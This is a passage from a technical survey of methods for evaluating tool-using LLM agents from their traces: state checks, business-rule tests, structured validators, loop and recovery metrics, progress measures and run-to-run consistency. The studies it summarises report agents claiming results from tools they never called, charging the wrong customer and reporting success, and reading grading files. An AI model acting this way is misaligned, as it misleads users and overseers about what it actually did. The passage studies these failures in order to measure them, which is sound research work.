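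Kappa is low because the rule and the judge both rarely called an answer grounded. The rule did so for 20.9% of answers and the judge for 6.4%. Two labellers with those rates would agree by chance on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 75% of runs, so the observed agreement of 77.6% is hardly better than chance.

Elkoussy and Perez's figures imply that most of the answers the judge accepted broke the rule, which does not support their conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. If every accepted answer had also passed the rule, the judge and the rule would have agreed on about 85% of runs. They agreed on 77.6%, which implies that only about 2.5% of answers passed both tests.

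The rule automatically passes a refusal, which contains no identifiers, and fails an otherwise well-supported answer over a single unmatched number. The judge's verdicts were not checked against human labels. The comparison shows that the two tests measure different things, but not which is closer to the truth. It does not apply to the ordering rules, which a program can check directly from the trace.

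### Comparing the final state

A state check compares what the database contains at the end of a run with what the evaluator specified it should contain, ignoring the path the agent took. For order 118, the expected state is a cancelled order and one refund to the original card. The order was cancelled, but the refund was issued as store credit, so the check fails. The evaluator has to choose which fields to compare, since timestamps and generated identifiers will differ between correct runs.

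State checks are especially useful when a tool's reply is unclear. If a refund request times out, the refund may still have gone through, and an agent that retries without checking may pay the customer twice. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores tasks of this kind on whether the agent finished correctly, whether it duplicated an effect, and whether it reported what was true.

But an agent can reach the correct final state without taking the steps needed to determine it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a support ticket's priority according to the number of characters in some text files. The agent set the priority to 2 without ever obtaining the counts. That priority happened to be correct because the true counts, 20 and 18, did not exceed the threshold of 20. A check of the final state would pass this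 run, but a rule requiring the agent to obtain the counts before setting the priority would fail it.

An agent can also reach a permitted state through forbidden actions. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database looks the same as if Bob had made the request.

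To find such faults, they had a language model extract business rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and infer others from general knowledge of the business. They then rewrote each rule in a "Given–When–Then" form. In one of their airline examples, *given* that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, *when* the customer asks to cancel, *then* the agent may cancel the booking.

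Cases where a rule forbids an action take more work to test. The airline allows cancellation if the customer booked within 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if it is a business flight, or if insurance covers the reason. A test of the prohibition has to make all four conditions false, because any one of them would allow the cancellation.

Quan and colleagues ran these tests on the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Code checked the calls and the database, and a language model judged conditions that depended on the conversation, such as whether the customer had consented. People then reviewed every run. Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 distinct rules, and those built on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121.

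An evaluator looking only at the final state could not have detected the violation in 60% of the faulty DeepSeek runs and 59% of the faulty Qwen runs. In 42% and 37% respectively, the database had not changed. In the other undetectable runs, the agent left a state that a rule-abiding run could also have produced, for example by making a change before the customer agreed to it.

These percentages cover only runs in which reviewers had confirmed a violation, and the tests were designed to provoke violations. When the simulated customer behaved straightforwardly, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 distinct rules in 504 runs. The 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave unnoticed in ordinary use, but it does show that a clean database is weak evidence that an agent followed the rules.

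The benchmark's own scoring relies mainly on the final database state. It counted 28 failures for the DeepSeek agents, but reviewers confirmed a broken business rule in only 7. An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, so the other 21 were not necessarily scoring errors, but they suggest that task failure is a poor substitute for checking the rules directly.

The rules can be wrong too. Reviewers judged 88% of the 551 refined rules to be correct. The errors included 30 rules with no basis in their source, such as a ban on post-office-box addresses. Of the 89 rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, 45 did not appear in the agents' instructions or tool descriptions, including the rule that Alice can't change Bob's booking. Quan and colleagues treat such violations as defects of the whole system, which the company might fix by having the tool check who owns the booking. An evaluator who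 wants to compare models should count these violations separately from violations of rules that the model had received.

### Four checks on the same trace

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, combines several of these methods in one program, which he calls a structured validator. It contains no language model. It applies four checks, and a run is correct only if it passes all of them. On the order-118 run, they would give the following results:

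| Check | What it requires | Order-118 run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent successfully called every required tool, in any required order | Pass |
| Parameters | The required calls ran with the right arguments | Fail: store credit instead of the card |
| State | The changes made are exactly the changes required | Fail: the refund has the wrong method |
| Answer | The answer contains every required value, and its claims match the tool results and the state | Fail: the message says the refund goes to the card |

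The parameter check uses the arguments as the harness ran them and ignores harmless differences in capitalization, spacing, date formats and the order of names in a list. The answer check looks for specific kinds of value, such as temperatures, prices, dates and drug names. It accepts simple calculations from the tool results, such as an average or a unit conversion. The state check does not apply to tasks that only read information.

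Gurram applied the validator to 33,583 traces from 13 agents, which used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so he could recompute what they should have returned. He replayed 10,396 stored calls and reproduced every observation except the dates on which forecasts had run. Several sessions shared the calendar and its contents could change, so for calendar tasks he relied on the result the agent had received from the correct call.

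The full record of steps survived for most traces, but only the final answer and the number of steps survived for 12,673, including all traces from the four models with downloadable weights. The validator could apply only the answer check to these. On traces that Gurram scored both ways, the answer check alone accepted 49.4% and all four checks together accepted 41.5%, so scores from the two methods are not comparable.

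The specification also needed checking. Each task file had a list of supposedly correct calls, but in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify (38%), the list contradicted the question the agent had received. The program that wrote the tasks had drawn some values at random twice, so the list might contain a different product or number of forecast days from the question. Gurram therefore derived the requirements from the question. With the original lists, the agents' average accuracy would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. Varying 20 smaller choices about formats and scoring, one at a time, never moved the average by more than 2.7 points.

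Three people had labelled 100 of the traces as correct or incorrect, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.877). The validator could score 85 of these traces, and its verdict differed from the human majority on 18. Gurram compared each of the 18 with the recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the human majority in none. The other two cases were ambiguous.

The people worked from reference texts that described the task without containing the answer, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". In eight of the 18 cases, the agent called no tool and only described a plausible result. In four others, the agent rightly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that did not exist, and the people marked it wrong because the reference assumed that the action had happened. Their high agreement shows that they consistently applied the same poor standard.

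The 16-to-0 result is only partly independent of the validator, because the adjudication used the same recomputed results. Only one person adjudicated, and nobody re-examined the 67 traces on which the people and the validator agreed, where both could have been wrong. Gurram also wrote the validator's text patterns while looking at parts of the same data. The replay is stronger evidence because it shows that the validator had the right facts to compare the answers with.

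### How the instrument changes the result

All the models in the study are old, and the harness hurt their performance, so the scores don't show what current agents can do. The study is useful for comparing ways of scoring the same traces. One alternative was text matching, which accepted an answer if it shared some of its opening text, or one of a few longer words, with the reference. Another was a majority vote of three LLM judges, which compared the answer with the same reference text.

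| Model | Structured validator | Text matching | Three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

The figures cover 306 runs per model, except for o3-mini, which had 35. The largest gap is for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which scored 63.4% by text matching and 5.6% by the validator. It ran no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers still passed text matching because they mentioned the city or event named in the reference. The two rankings also had little in common, with o3-mini first by the validator and second to last by text matching.

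Gurram then tested whether the instruments could detect damage he caused himself. In each damaged run, he changed one argument of the agent's first tool call after the model had written it and before the tool ran. The new value was valid but wrong, such as Manchester in place of London. The agent received the result for Manchester and carried on. It could recover only by noticing the mismatch and calling the tool again.

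He compared each damaged run with an ordinary run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models. The error rate, as measured by the validator, was 52.4% in the ordinary runs and 74.5% in the damaged runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the damaged run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the ordinary run was wrong in 47.

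Errors rose by only 2.5 points when scored by the three LLM judges, with a confidence interval that included zero. The judges had already marked 67.2% of the ordinary runs as wrong, so few verdicts could get worse. When scored by text matching, errors fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference answer.

Part of the validator's effect follows from its definition. If the agent never repeats the call with the right argument, the run fails the parameter check, whatever the answer contains. This happened in 157 of the 286 pairs. But the answer also failed its own check in 135 of those, and dropping the other 22 would lower the estimate only to about 20 points.

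In 376 pairs, the damaged run made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. The error rate in these pairs rose by 44.7 points. This group is selected by what happened after the damage, but the result suggests that the overall average understates the harm a wrong argument does once a tool has acted on it.

The experiment is strong evidence against grading answers by comparing them with a description of the task. It is much weaker evidence against LLM judges in general, because these judges saw neither the tool results nor a reference containing the correct values. The judges' instructions also mattered a great deal. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. The human labels also had problems.

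The scoring method also changed the conclusion about a safety measure. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as scored by text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. When scored by the validator, the monitor did worse than random selection. Of the 186 verifiable tasks on which it withheld an answer, the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong, while a random selection would have included about 130 wrong answers. Earlier versions of the study relied on the text-based scores and reported that the monitor worked, but Gurram has withdrawn that claim.

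### Results reported without a call

Some agents reported results from tools they had never run. Gurram counted a trace as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the final answer gave a tool result or claimed a completed action. He excluded refusals, empty answers and statements of what the agent intended to do. This check needs only a reliable record of which calls ran, so it works without a reference path or a known correct answer.

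In the runs for the wrong-argument experiment, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. The GPT-4o figure comes from only 50 traces. The rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged and rarely flagged a trace that the judge did not, so the rates are lower bounds.

The harness caused much of this. It prompted models to write their tool requests as ordinary text and did not stop them after a request, so a model could write a request and a final answer in the same response, before any result existed. When one did, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. Of the 469 commercial-model traces with no executed call, 462 contained a request and an answer in the same response.

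The same model could behave quite differently with another interface. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of traces in this harness, but in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. Simulating the tools probably wasn't the cause. In a separate test, four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks with both simulated and real tools, and their fabrication rates were similar, at 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

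Fabrication can make an agent look robust. Damaging the arguments in Gemini-2.0-Flash's tool calls raised its error rate by only 0.6 points, but the model ran no tool in 165 of its 175 damaged runs, so there was rarely an argument to damage. An earlier version of the study counted this as the model rejecting 95% of the wrong arguments. Evaluators who test agents by damaging their calls should therefore report how many calls ran.

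Gurram suggests using the model's built-in format for tool calls, stopping generation after each request, or rejecting a final answer that follows a request the harness has not yet run. An evaluator needs the model's complete responses to tell whether a past evaluation had the same problem, because a log of executed calls would show that no tool ran but would omit the model's request for one.

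## Measuring effort, repetition, progress and consistency within and across runs

Scoring runs against a specification requires someone to write one for every task, but many measurements don't need one. From the trace alone, an evaluator can count how often calls failed and how often the agent repeated itself, and check whether it got past its errors. These measurements describe how a run went, not whether it was right, and each can mislead in a different way.

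### Failures, repeats and recoveries

The table shows five measures for the seven calls of the order-118 run. Two calls count as the same if they have the same tool name and arguments.

| Measure | Formula | Order-118 run |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-action rate | Calls that ran without an error / all calls | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Loop rate | 1 − distinct calls / all calls | 1 − 5/7 = 0.29 |
| Repeated failures | Number of failed calls identical to a failed call just before | 1 |
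| Recovery rate | Streaks of failed calls that the agent got past / all such streaks | 1/1 = 1 |
| Path efficiency | Shortest known number of calls / calls made | 3/7 = 0.43 |

Xu's survey includes both the valid-action rate and the loop rate. The two rates use the same fraction here only by coincidence, because the failed calls were 1 and 2 and the repeated calls were 2 and 5.

The valid-action rate shows whether an agent can operate its tools, but not whether its calls were sensible, so the refund to store credit counts as valid. The rate also depends on how the evaluator finds errors. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, searches each result for error keywords and treats the error count as a lower bound, because a call can go wrong without producing such a word. Keywords can also produce false alarms, because an email that the agent retrieves may contain the word "failed".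 *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email, therefore reads the structured status of each response instead.

The loop rate rises when an agent gets stuck, but also when it has a good reason to repeat a call. In call 5, the agent looked up order 118 a second time. This may have been unnecessary, or the agent may have been checking that the order still hadn't shipped before cancelling it.

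Some repeated actions are harmless because something changed in between, as when an agent reruns the tests after an edit. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts a step as repeated only from the third time the agent takes the same action in the same state. By that rule, the order-118 run has no repeats. Across three benchmarks, 159 of 334 runs contained at least one repeated step. Of those, 24 still succeeded, so the paper uses repetition as a sign that an agent may need help rather than as a label for failure.

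Exact matching misses an agent that rewords the same search slightly each time. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for reducing wasted tool calls, also looks for near-duplicates, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two calls are near-duplicates if they use the same tool, the words in their arguments have a similarity of at least 0.8, and their results have a similarity of at least 0.9. The condition on results matters because similar calls often do different work. *EmailBench* notes that an agent may call the same tool several times in a row to fetch the next page of a list or to retrieve several records. Those calls return new content, so they would usually not count as near-duplicates.

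Repeated calls often accompany wrong answers. *CARE-PO* found them in 116 of 183 runs that contained some form of redundancy, and 68.1% of those 116 ended in error. This doesn't show that the repeats caused the errors, since an agent that cannot solve a task has more reason to repeat calls.

A loop can also involve more than one call. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, count an action as repetitive only if it is identical to the one before. An agent that alternates between two pages (A, B, A, B) therefore has no repetitive actions, although its loop rate is 0.5. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in how coding agents work, labels such cycles separately. Even a simple count needs a precise rule. Shahnovsky and Dror's worked example counts both clicks when an agent clicks the same filter twice, for a total of 2 repetitive actions out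 of 6, but their definition counts only the second.

The harness can greatly change how often an agent repeats itself. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that plan a sequence of calls in advance. Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it chose one call at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned ahead. An evaluator therefore cannot attribute a high loop rate to the model without testing the model in another harness.

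Recovery is harder to define than failure. The recovery rate in the table treats calls 1 and 2 as one streak of errors, which the agent ended by searching with the email address instead of the name. *LiveClawBench* scores each error separately and gives credit if the agent then changed the arguments or switched tools. The order-118 agent did so after the second error but not after the first, so it would score 1/2.

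Whether an identical retry deserves credit depends on the error. Repeating the first search would have been reasonable if it had timed out, but pointless if the tool had rejected the customer's name. *When Tools Fail* (2026) handles this by injecting faults of known kinds. An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route, or stops when the task has become impossible. The benchmark scores recovery separately from task success. It also measures how efficiently the agent recovered by comparing the number of calls after the fault with the smallest number that would have been enough.

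Averages of these measures often leave out some runs or errors. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports the share of steps spent in loops only for runs that contain a loop, and averages recovery time only over successful recoveries. An agent that recovered quickly from one error and failed to recover from all the others would still have an excellent average recovery time. Reports should therefore state how many runs or errors each average covers.

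*LiveClawBench* also measures the share of writes to files that the agent had not read first, and the share of writes followed by a read or a test within the next three steps. In the order-118 run, the agent looked up the order before changing it but did not follow the cancellation or the refund with a look-up, so it does well on the first measure and scores 0/2 on the second.

### Path length and effort

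Path efficiency is the only measure in the table that needs an outside benchmark. For order 118, the shortest known path is the reference path of three calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets efficiency to 0 for failed runs, so that an agent gains nothing by giving up early. A similar score, success weighted by path length (SPL), comes from research on navigation. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of agent metrics, give it as

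SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* · *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of runs, *Sᵢ* is 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest path, and *pᵢ* is the length of the path the agent took. The order-118 run has a raw efficiency of 3/7, but it contributes 0 to SPL because the refund went to the wrong place.

The maximum in the formula stops an agent from scoring above 1 if it finds a shorter path than the benchmark's. It also hides skipped checks, so an agent that cancelled order 118 and refunded the card without looking the order up would reach the correct state in two calls and score 1. Path efficiency is safest when the evaluator also applies a rule such as "look up before writing".

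A single measure of a run's length can combine different kinds of waste. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark in which agents book journeys for users, compares successful runs with a human reference and counts extra tool calls separately from extra turns of conversation. In one run, the agent made unnecessary calls because it guessed at places before using the destination it was given. In another, it kept asking the user about decisions the user had already delegated to it. The second run would look efficient if the evaluator counted only tool calls, although the user would probably find it more annoying.

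*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) scores agents without a reference path by dividing the amount of evidence the answer needed by the total amount the agent collected. This suits questions that can be answered by many routes, but someone must still decide which evidence was necessary. An agent also scores lower if it consults a second source to confirm the first.

### Distance from a known solution

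Counting calls does not show whether an agent was getting closer to a solution. For coding tasks, an evaluator can reconstruct the files after every edit and compare them with fixes that are known to work. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, did this for about 154,000 runs by 38 models in a single harness. They define the distance at time *t* as

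*D*(*t*) = min over known fixes *x* of [1 − (changes in *x* that the agent has made by time *t*) / (all changes in *x*)]

The distance starts at 1, when the agent has edited nothing, and reaches 0 when the files contain every change in one of the known fixes. To measure backtracking, Gupta and colleagues also track *M*(*t*), the lowest distance the run has reached so far. Backtracking is then

*B*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)

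Suppose a fix consists of four changes. An agent makes two of them (*D* = 0.5), undoes one (*D* = 0.75) and then completes the fix (*D* = 0). After the second step, its best distance is still 0.5, so *B* = 0.25, which means the agent has undone a quarter of the full fix.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047 and Opus's at 0.014. Both figures are small because the two models usually wrote the whole patch in a single edit (70% of runs for Opus and 77% for Gemini), which leaves little to undo. The threefold difference therefore probably comes from a minority of runs. Backtracking is not always a mistake. In one Gemini run, the agent deliberately reverted its change, found a second bug as a result, and then solved the task.

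Models can also differ in when they make progress. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark of larger repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.7 had the same solve rate and almost no backtracking, but the median GPT-5.6-Sol run had covered half the distance 41% of the way through the run, compared with 69% for the median Grok 4.7 run.

This measure has two main weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues can compare a run only with the fixes they have, so an agent that writes a valid but unfamiliar fix appears to be far from any solution. The distance also ignores anything the agent adds beyond the known fix. If an agent makes all four changes and then breaks another part of the program, *D* stays at 0, so tests are still needed to determine whether the run succeeded.

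### Correct code that later edits destroy

Some agents find the right code but change it incorrectly. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, tested whether failed agents were looking in the wrong place. They compared 16,758 runs with the reference fix for each task, recording which files the agent opened and which functions it read and edited. In two of the three harnesses, the five more capable models had usually looked in the right place even when they failed. In 60–69% of those failed runs, the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the reference fix changes.

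Kim and colleagues then classified 914 such failures by SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In 266 of them (29.1%), the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived into the final patch. In another 97 (10.6%), an intermediate edit shared more than half of its text with the reference fix, but the agent later overwrote or corrupted it. They group these two patterns as "coherence collapse", which makes it the largest category, at 39.7% of the failures.

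An edit can share half its text with a correct fix and still be wrong. Kim and colleagues compared the 97 edits in the smaller group with the reference fixes piece by piece and found that 5 were identical, 25 were nearly identical, 66 matched partly and 1 was different. They ran the benchmark's tests on the five identical edits, and all five passed. Five agents therefore had a working fix and destroyed it, but it is unclear whether the other 92 were close to one.

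The classification rule for the larger group cannot distinguish confusion from a reasonable search in which every attempt failed. A second annotator applied the same rule to 100 cases and agreed well with the original labels when choosing between coherence collapse, faulty logic and everything else (kappa of 0.80). This shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that it identifies why a run failed. The pattern also appears in a second benchmark, PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages. Coherence collapse accounted for 32.3% of 455 comparable failures there.

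Kim and colleagues suggest that harnesses save a checkpoint whenever an edit passes the existing tests. This would have preserved the five correct fixes if those tests could detect them. But the researchers found these fixes by comparing them with the reference fix and confirmed them with the benchmark's tests. An agent in ordinary use has no reference fix or benchmark tests, and a project's existing tests may not cover the bug the agent is trying to fix.

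People can also judge progress without a reference fix by reading the trace. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and settled them. The labels marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16.

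These figures suggest that an agent can work for some time on a run that is already lost without any error message appearing. But the annotators marked the decisive error after seeing the whole run, and the point of no recovery shows only that this agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.

### Passing runs with a poor process

Conversely, a run can pass despite poor work, like the 122 Lucky Passes that Sahoo and colleagues identified. Their method does need a reference, which they build for each task by merging at least five other successful runs into a graph. Shared steps become one node, and different strategies become branches. They score a run on how much of the graph it covers, whether its steps follow a plausible order, and whether it explores, edits and tests at about the same points as the runs in the graph.

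They sorted the 122 runs into five groups:

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made repeated, disorganised attempts until one worked | 42 | 34.4% |
| The agent wrote a partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 | 33.6% |
| The agent made a short run and never verified its fix | 19 | 15.6% |
| The agent took a valid but unusual approach | 15 | 12.3% |
| The agent explored at great length without focus | 5 | 4.1% |

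The runs in the first group, 3.7% of all successful runs, succeeded by brittle trial and error, as the name suggests. Blind retries, in which an agent repeats similar actions without diagnosing the failure, wasted 11.4 steps per occurrence in Lucky Passes and 2.7 in the best runs.

The second group is arguably more serious, because the fix may be incomplete. Better tests would catch an incomplete fix without any analysis of the trace. The label "lucky" seems wrong for the fourth group, since these agents found valid solutions and scored badly mainly because other agents had worked differently.

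Sahoo and colleagues chose the cutoff for a Lucky Pass using one scoring formula, then applied it to a second formula with different components, so the Lucky Pass total is not a natural estimate of how common poor work is. The first formula still performed about as well on new data as on their pilot runs, separating passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.766 on the 1,815 runs they had not used for tuning.

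Lucky Passes also cluster by task, with ten of the 47 tasks producing 63.1% of them. The share of a model's passes that were lucky may therefore partly reflect which tasks it solved. Still, some models differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9% of its runs, and 0.5% of those passes were lucky, while Opus 4.6 passed 77.3%, and 18.7% of those were lucky.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Measuring whether an agent behaves consistently requires running it on the same task more than once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for general assistance. They measured how consistent the outcomes, actions and resource use were across runs.

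If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that makes five attempts scores 1 if it succeeds in all of them or fails all of them. One failure in five lowers the score to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04. The score measures how predictable the agent is, so it has to be read alongside the success rate.

The resource score is calculated by dividing the standard deviation of each quantity, such as money spent, time taken or number of calls, by its mean. The ratios are then averaged, and the result is converted to a score between 0 and 1.

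Two measures of consistency compare sequences of actions. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the sequences share no action types. The second compares the order of actions, using the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each consistency score is 1 minus the resulting value.

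Suppose the order-118 agent tries its task again. This time it uses four calls to search by email, look up the order, cancel it and refund the original card. The table compares this run with the first one.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tools used (Jaccard similarity) | 4/4 = 1 |
| Distinct calls, including arguments (Jaccard similarity) | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Frequency of each tool | 0.96 |
| Sequence of tools | 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 |
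| Outcome | (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0 |

The agent used the same tools in both runs, so comparing only tool names misses the one difference that mattered to the customer, which was where the refund went. Comparing arguments as well detects this difference, but gives it no more weight than the extra search by name.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more consistent in how often they took each action than in the sequence of their actions. They call this a "what but not when" pattern, meaning that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. That conclusion needs more support. In the example, the two runs use the tools in the same order and differ only in how often the agent repeated a step, yet they score 0.96 on frequency and 0.57 on sequence. Edit distance increases with differences in length as well as order, and the two scores are not on a common scale, so a gap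 between them could appear even if agents never changed the order of their work.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. They tried to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero, since temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. Differences between reasoning models and the others may therefore partly reflect the settings.

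How much consistency is desirable depends on the work. A bank that has to audit how an agent handles refunds has good reason to want the same steps every time. For open-ended creative work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the consistency of actions out of the score.

### Comparing what runs did to the computer

A trace records the calls an agent made, but not everything those calls caused. If an agent runs a script that reads dozens of files and contacts several websites, the trace may contain only the command that started it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records this activity from outside the agent by logging the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system. In one run, a single piece of code looked up seven titles and made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of academic publications.

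AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted. For each of these three types, it calculates the proportion *p*(*r*) of the activity that involved each resource *r*. The similarity of runs *a* and *b* is

sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*pₐ*(*r*), *p_b*(*r*)) / Σ max(*pₐ*(*r*), *p_b*(*r*))

AgentSpy then averages the result over the three types and, for a set of runs, over all pairs. Because the formula uses proportions, two runs that contact the same websites in the same proportions have a host similarity of 1, even if one contacts them twice as often. The score therefore measures whether an agent changed its approach, but it may not reflect a large change in effort.

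In one task, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. It passed all nine tests in each of three runs, and the similarity of the set of runs was 0.64. The first two runs used similar commands (0.67), but the third had a similarity of only 0.36 with each of them. In that run, the agent turned to general web searches after its database look-ups proved inconclusive. The list of commands and hosts shows where the third run departed from the others, which is more useful to a developer than the score alone.

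To test the measure, Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times on each of 77 tasks. They compared sets of runs from the same task with sets that mixed in runs from another task. Runs in the unmixed sets were more similar to each other in 92.2% of comparisons. This test was fairly easy because they chose the other task to be as different as possible. It shows that the score can be used to distinguish unrelated work, but not that it can be used to rank two agents with nearly the same consistency.

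AgentSpy also measures skill coverage. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference documents that developers provide for a type of task, and coverage is the share of its files that the agent read, wrote or ran. In the bibliography task, the agent read only the main instructions in two runs (coverage of 1/14) and also ran a script in the third (2/14). The script failed because a required software package was missing, but a file counts as covered even if it was no use. Low coverage can also mislead, because an agent may need only one of the documents.

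The researchers then inspected tasks in which all three runs had passed. In 18% of cases the agent did things unrelated to the task, in 17% it did not use the developers' guidance, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. An agent that reads the grading files in every run is behaving consistently, so a high similarity score would not have revealed this problem.

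## Comparing agents and linking behaviour to success

If one agent runs a project's tests twelve times per task and another runs them three times, the difference may come from the models, from different tasks, harnesses or effort settings, or from an unusual run by one of the agents. Linking a behaviour to success is harder still, because a hard task or a weak model can change both how an agent works and whether it succeeds.

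### What to hold fixed

To attribute a difference to the model, an evaluator has to give both agents the same tasks, harness and effort setting, and run each of them several times.

A comparison of two agents should use the same tasks, because agents work longer on harder ones. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. Both agents should also face the same tool faults, since an agent that encounters more errors has more chances to retry or recover.

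Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and it also changes what the agent does. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 110 tasks at four effort levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The average number of actions rose from 31.3 at the lowest level to 54.4 at the highest, and exploring and reading accounted for 55% of the increase. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The number of test runs barely changed (4.7 to 5.4, with a confidence interval that included no change). An evaluator who compared two models at different effort settings could easily attribute to the model a difference in care that came from the setting.

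The harness affects which tools an agent uses and sometimes how well it performs. A shared set of action labels can correct for differences in tools but not in success. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared SWE-agent with OpenHands and found that solve rates differed by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3.8 points for the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the model matters more than the harness. Agents with the same model in different harnesses had the same outcome on 71–93% of tasks, compared with 47–88% for agents with different models in the same harness. These figures partly reflect differences in solve rates. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%, so their outcomes could have matched on at most 48.5% of tasks.

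Results vary from run to run even with everything else fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that serves a model is not perfectly repeatable. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

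A difference of two or three points between single runs may be due to chance. When a score depends on the number of attempts, the scores being compared must also use the same number. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

### Agents with nearly the same solve rate

Badertdinov and Golubev used their 143,209 traces to test whether agents that succeed equally often also work alike. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. The median difference in solve rate was 0.4 points.

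They compared each pair on six measures:

- the number of actions
- the share of actions spent exploring and reading
- the number of edits to files other than tests
- the number of test runs
- the number of repeated failures
- the number of actions after the last edit or passing test

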